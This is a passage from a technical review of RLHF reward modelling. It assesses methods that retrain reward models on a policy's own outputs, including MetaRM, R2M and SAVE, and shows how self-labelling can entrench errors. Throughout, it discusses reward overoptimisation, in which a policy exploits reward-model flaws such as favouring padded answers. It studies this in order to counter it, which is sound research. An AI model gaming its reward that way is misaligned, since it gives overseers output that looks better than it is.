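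They justify this weighting by imagining that the current policy repeatedly writes two responses to a prompt from the data set, and that only pairs the data set already labels are kept. Each labelled pair then appears in proportion to π(A) · π(B). This would reproduce the policy's own distribution if the data set contained every possible pair exactly once. But real data contain mostly the pairs that the old policy was likely to write, so the weighted data still favor those pairs. Ackermann and colleagues show that the weight is a valid correction only if the old policy wrote every response with equal probability.

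Weighted preference optimization can shift the mix of answers in the wrong direction. If we treat each kind of answer in the padded-answer example as a single text, weighting the starting policy's answers by their probability at β = 0.5 reduces the share of padded answers from 0.1% to 0.05%, although the current policy writes them 19.8% of the time. The exact ratio for padded answers is large because the starting policy rarely wrote them, but the formula for weighted preference optimization leaves out the starting policy's probability.

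In practice, Zhou and colleagues use a different weight from the derived one. They divide each token's probability by the probability expected for a token sampled from the policy at that point, then take the geometric mean of the results. This gives the policy's own outputs weights close to one, even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, with five seeds per method. An automatic evaluator compared the policies' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with the new method for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Without the adjustment for uncertainty, the Mistral policy reached only 22.0%. They acknowledge that the method doesn't fully replace preference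 data from the policy itself.

The benefit was less reliable elsewhere. Weighted preference optimization is ahead of DPO in only three of six settings in Ackermann and colleagues' table, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. They used the version without the adjustment for uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead uses importance ratios and controls their variance, and reports less overoptimization than with other forms of regularization.

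A further test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that weighted preference optimization doesn't work mainly by approximating the current policy's distribution. A valid correction for the difference in distribution has to weight both responses in a pair, but weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well. Weighting by the preferred response alone was worse than unweighted DPO in most settings. DPO makes rejected responses less likely, which helps little when the policy would hardly ever write them anyway. Giving less weight to pairs with such rejected responses may help for that reason, whether or not the weighted data resemble the policy's own outputs.

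## Can the policy's unlabelled outputs repair the reward model?

A policy in training generates thousands of new responses, which a developer can collect without paying annotators. These responses show what kind of text the reward model now has to score, but not which of two responses is better. Importance weighting avoids this problem because it uses only pairs that people have judged. A method that learns from unlabelled outputs has to get its rankings from another source, and the reward model will learn any errors in that source's rankings.

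The cheapest source of labels for the policy's outputs is the reward model itself, and its judgments can be better than some of the labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on data for which Anthropic's researchers had agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average gave the higher score to the response that the labeller had rejected. New reward models trained only on the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved them. The original ten models had in effect learned enough from the correct labels to disagree with many of the wrong ones. This works if wrong labels are a minority and don't follow a consistent pattern, which may not be true of a reward model's errors on a changed policy's outputs.

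### Stretching the scores

MetaRM, the method developed by Dou and colleagues, responds to their finding that a reward model's scores move closer together during training. It retrains the reward model by repeating four steps:

1. Sample k responses to each of several prompts from the current policy, and measure how far apart their scores are.
2. Change the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that moves the scores further apart.
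3. Using the changed parameters, compute the usual Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of old labelled pairs, and find the gradient that would reduce it.
4. Return to the original parameters and apply that gradient to them.

The measure in step 1 is

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ( |r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)| ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to a prompt. Because of the absolute value, J ignores which response ought to score higher. Step 2 therefore widens whatever differences exist, including wrong ones. The old labels are the only source of information about quality, and they can correct a wrong ranking only if they contain something similar.

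Dou and colleagues argue that the combined update learns most from the labelled pairs that also help separate the current outputs, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the earlier word-counting reward model awards 0.5 points per 100 extra words, and a labeller prefers an answer that is 100 words longer. Ordinary training pushes the award up with a strength of σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If step 2 first raises the award to 0.7, the push is σ(−0.7), or 0.33, so the scores spread out more slowly than they would without step 2. In the experiments, the scores spread out more under MetaRM, so a large network evidently doesn't behave like this simple case.

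The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. Each round retrained the reward model on the same human labels plus the latest unlabelled outputs, then optimised the policy again. Human evaluators compared the results with the starting policy's responses on 100 prompts per task.

| Round | Harmlessness: wins / losses | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
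| 1 | 48% / 20% | 44% / 17% | 54% / 30% |
| 2 | 63% / 9% | 65% / 8% | 57% / 31% |
| 3 | 72% / 6% | 69% / 2% | 63% / 22% |
| 4 | 68% / 5% | 65% / 12% | 77% / 16% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% / 19% |

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is four to five percentage points, so the fall from 72% to 68% on harmlessness could be due to chance. But the win rate fell in the last round of all three tasks, and on the dialogue data the reward was still rising in the fourth round, which looks like overoptimization. Dou and colleagues accept that the method has a limit, and they need human or GPT-4 evaluations to tell when a run has reached it.

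The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO, winning 58% of harmlessness comparisons and losing 18%. However, the researchers did not repeat the rounds with a reward model retrained on the old labels alone, so part of the gain may come from extra optimisation. They measured the retrained reward models' accuracy only on held-out pairs from the old data, where it was about the same as with ordinary training.

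### Trusting the most common answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) proposes reward learning on policy, a method that ranks responses using agreement among the policy's own samples. After an ordinary round of RLHF, the trained policy writes ten responses to each prompt. A separate language model then clusters responses that entail each other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too. If the largest cluster contains enough of the ten responses, the method creates a synthetic label, with the highest-scoring response in that cluster as the preferred response and a random response from the other clusters as the rejected one. The researchers then retrain the reward model on both the human and synthetic labels, and train a new policy from the starting policy.

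The idea comes from questions with one right answer, where a model's most frequent answer tends to be more reliable than a single sample. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the policy is right 70% of the time, the right answer has a majority in 85% of sets of ten samples and the wrong one in 5%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the right answer has a majority in 17% of sets and the wrong one in 63%. Voting therefore tends to reinforce the policy's more common answer, even when that answer is wrong. It is also of little use for a request such as writing a poem, since two good poems rarely entail each other.

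A second version of the method creates no labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same information, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share and discard the rest. This may remove superficial features of the new text. But a reward model has to detect differences in quality between those responses, and only the human labels, which stay in the training data, discourage the network from discarding those differences too.

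Lang and colleagues tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with 10,000 preference pairs. Human evaluators preferred the policy's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time with synthetic labels, 56.5% with the second version and 55.1% with PPO. The test had 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, and the PPO figure came from an earlier paper. Simulated evaluators also favoured the new method on this test and two smaller ones, by 3 to 5 points for the version with synthetic labels.

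Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the synthetic-label method, so they wrote their own version. The table shows its win rates and PPO's in the experiments described earlier.

| Task and policy | PPO | Reward learning on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 57.1% ± 9.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

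The first row gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds, and the other rows have one seed each. The spread in the first row is so large that its 5.8-point deficit is weak evidence that the method does harm. The spread also suggests that the result depends heavily on which synthetic labels a run produces, which is a concern. PPO trained on 300,000 sampled summaries and the new method on 200,000, so the summary comparisons somewhat favour PPO. Still, the new method won only one of the four comparisons, and the original improvement was small.

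### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model an additional input: the policy's last-layer hidden states for each response the policy samples. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of a language model uses to represent a token.

An ordinary reward model summarises the prompt and response in a single vector, which a final layer, the scoring head, turns into a score. R2M uses this vector to select relevant information from the policy's hidden states through attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different tokens. It then blends the result with the original vector, whose weight gradually falls during training from 100% to a minimum of 60% or 70%, depending on the experiment.

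Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain useful information. In a sample of 200 labelled responses, the hidden states of two preferred or two rejected responses were more alike than those of one preferred and one rejected response. The reward model still has to learn how to use this information, and R2M trains it to do so using its own rankings. After each policy update on the chat task, R2M treats the highest-scoring of eight responses to a prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and the Bradley–Terry loss widens the difference between their scores. If the highest-scoring response is bad, this training reinforces the reward model's mistake.

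A second term, with 30% of the weight in the loss, is meant to keep the eight scores from becoming too similar. It rescales them to a standard spread, converts them to probabilities and penalises an even distribution. Because the rescaling removes the overall size of the differences, the term mainly encourages the model to score one response well above the rest, whether or not that response is better. Training updates only the attention layer and the scoring head, which keeps the extra computation small.

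The paper proves that R2M has a smaller upper bound on its error than an ordinary reward model. But the proof assumes that the blended vector already partly resembles an ideal vector that reflects people's true preferences. It therefore relies on information about those preferences that the unlabelled outputs don't contain.

The experiments tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. The chat figures are an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat ability. GPT-4 judged the summaries, which came from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

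| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring head trained on its own rankings, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, but no further training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | – |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling alone helped on chat but lowered the summary win rate by more than eight points. The full method did better than self-labelling on both tasks. Replacing the hidden states with noise removed the benefit on chat, so the hidden states seem to contribute something the reward model lacked.

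The paper also measured accuracy on 1,024 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback's test set. The original reward model scored 72.3%. Adding the untrained attention layer lowered accuracy to 68–69%, and training then raised it to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. These gains are too large to be sampling noise, and they came without new labels. But the pairs were fixed and other models had written the responses, so the test did not measure accuracy on the policy's own outputs. For those outputs, the paper reports that R2M gives higher average scores than the fixed reward model and treats this as a good sign. Without independent labels, the higher scores could equally mean that R2M overrates the outputs.

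### Comparing each output with an average

Labelling the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair can mislead the reward model when all the responses are equally good. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt asking for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The responses "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" are both correct, but the reward model scores them 7.47 and 7.72. If they are labelled as rejected and preferred, the reward model can learn only a spurious preference about wording.

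Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. In the example this prediction is 5.38, so SAVE treats both answers as good. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model subtracts the predicted average from each score.
2. SAVE drops responses too close to the average. At first they must differ from it by at least 1.10 points, but the requirement shrinks to zero by the middle of training.
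3. The loss pushes the remaining above-average scores up relative to the average and the below-average ones down. It also pulls the above-average scores towards one another.
4. The predicted average is adjusted to fit the observed scores, and the policy trains on the updated rewards.

The ranking signal is again the reward model's own score, now compared with its average score. A bad response with an above-average score therefore counts as a good one.

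SAVE includes a theoretical argument that the policy and the reward model are opponents in a game, in which the policy finds responses that expose the reward model's weaknesses and the reward model learns to handle them. However, the reward model's loss is defined by its own verdicts, so reducing it makes those verdicts more clear-cut without necessarily making them agree with people. The argument also assumes that optimising the policy increases the reward model's true error.

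The researchers started from a public 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. The policy in these runs was Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% |
| More training on labelled data | 76.4% |
| Highest and lowest scores as labels | 76.1% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE, with the policy training | 77.3% |

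The last two rows suggest that outputs from a changing policy are more useful than those from a fixed one. But SAVE reached only 76.8% and 76.5% with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as whether the policy was training.

The effect on policies was somewhat clearer. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% after GRPO with the original reward model, 53.3% when the policy and reward model trained together under SAVE, and 54.2% when a fresh policy trained against the finished SAVE reward model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, training with the original reward model lowered the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while a fresh policy trained with the finished SAVE reward model reached 33.9%. A language model judged the responses in both tests.

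Neither the R2M paper nor the SAVE paper reports the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs against independent labels. Their benchmarks show that the reward models became better at ranking other models' text. Both methods also produced better policies, which is indirect evidence that the rewards improved on the policy's own outputs, but this doesn't show whether the new reward models correct the errors that a drifting policy exploits.

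### How self-labelling can entrench an error

In the earlier example with plain, good and padded answers, the reward model gives a padded answer 3 points and a good one 1 point, although their true rewards are −2 and 1. The model therefore gives the padded answer an 88% chance of being preferred, which is σ(2). If a developer uses that 88% as the training label, the prediction already matches the label, so the gradient is zero and the error remains. If the developer rounds it up to a certain win, as the highest-and-lowest rule does, the gradient increases the padded answer's lead and makes the error worse.

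Suppose that self-labelling multiplies every score by 1.5. Accuracy stays the same, but the policy's optimum under the KL penalty changes:

| | Original scores | Scores after self-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, good and padded scores | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1.5, 4.5 |
| Padded answers at β = 0.5 | 19.8% | 74% |
| Average gold reward at β = 0.5 | −0.04 | −1.29 |

Keeping the old human labels in the training data may not prevent this. If the data contain as many human-labelled comparisons from the starting policy as self-labelled comparisons from the policy at β = 0.5, wrong labels that favour padded answers outnumber the relevant human labels by about 160 to one.

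At β = 0.5, ten responses from the policy might include four plain answers, four good ones and two padded ones. Reward learning on policy would create no label from this set if it required a cluster of at least five. But once 74% of the policy's answers are padded, about 97% of sets of ten would contain a padded cluster that large, and the method would label those answers as preferred. SAVE's filter would drop the good answers for almost the first half of training because their scores are so close to the average of 0.95. For most of that time, the loss would push the scores of padded answers further above those of plain ones. Later, with the good answers included, the loss would pull the padded and good scores together, which would shrink the error but would not train the reward model to rank the good answers higher.

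Self-labelling can still improve a reward model indirectly, because training on correctly ranked pairs changes parameters that also affect other pairs. This may be how R2M gained accuracy on UltraFeedback. The improvement depends on most of the self-assigned labels being right. In the example, nearly all the labels would be right on mixed pairs from the starting policy, where little improvement is needed, but only half would be right on mixed pairs from the policy at β = 0.5.

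### Where new information could come from

Agreement between the policy's samples is only partly independent of the reward model, because the policy was trained to score highly on that reward model. A developer could instead look for agreement among samples from the starting policy, which optimisation hasn't affected. This would avoid rewarding habits the policy picked up during optimisation, but it could still reward mistakes the starting policy already made.

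A reward model has usually learned most of what it can from its old human labels. More training on labelled UltraFeedback pairs only raised the chat win rate from 28.4% to 30.5% in the R2M experiments, and the average benchmark accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4% in the SAVE experiments. Old labels can still help if they teach a rule that also holds for the new outputs. For example, enough comparisons involving padding would teach the reward model to penalize padding even in answers much longer than those it was trained on.

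A stronger judge can supply a new verdict on every pair of current outputs. This is no longer learning from unlabelled text, because the judge replaces the annotators, and its errors matter instead of theirs. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as a judge, it slightly favoured whichever response came first, so for their evaluations they presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. This check can detect errors that depend on the order of the responses, but not a preference for flattery or length that holds in both orders.

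To find those errors, people have to label a random sample of the policy's current outputs. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in the judge's accuracy from 72% to 66% takes about 930 independent pairs per checkpoint. That is far fewer labels than retraining a reward model usually requires, but the developer has to collect new ones as the policy changes.
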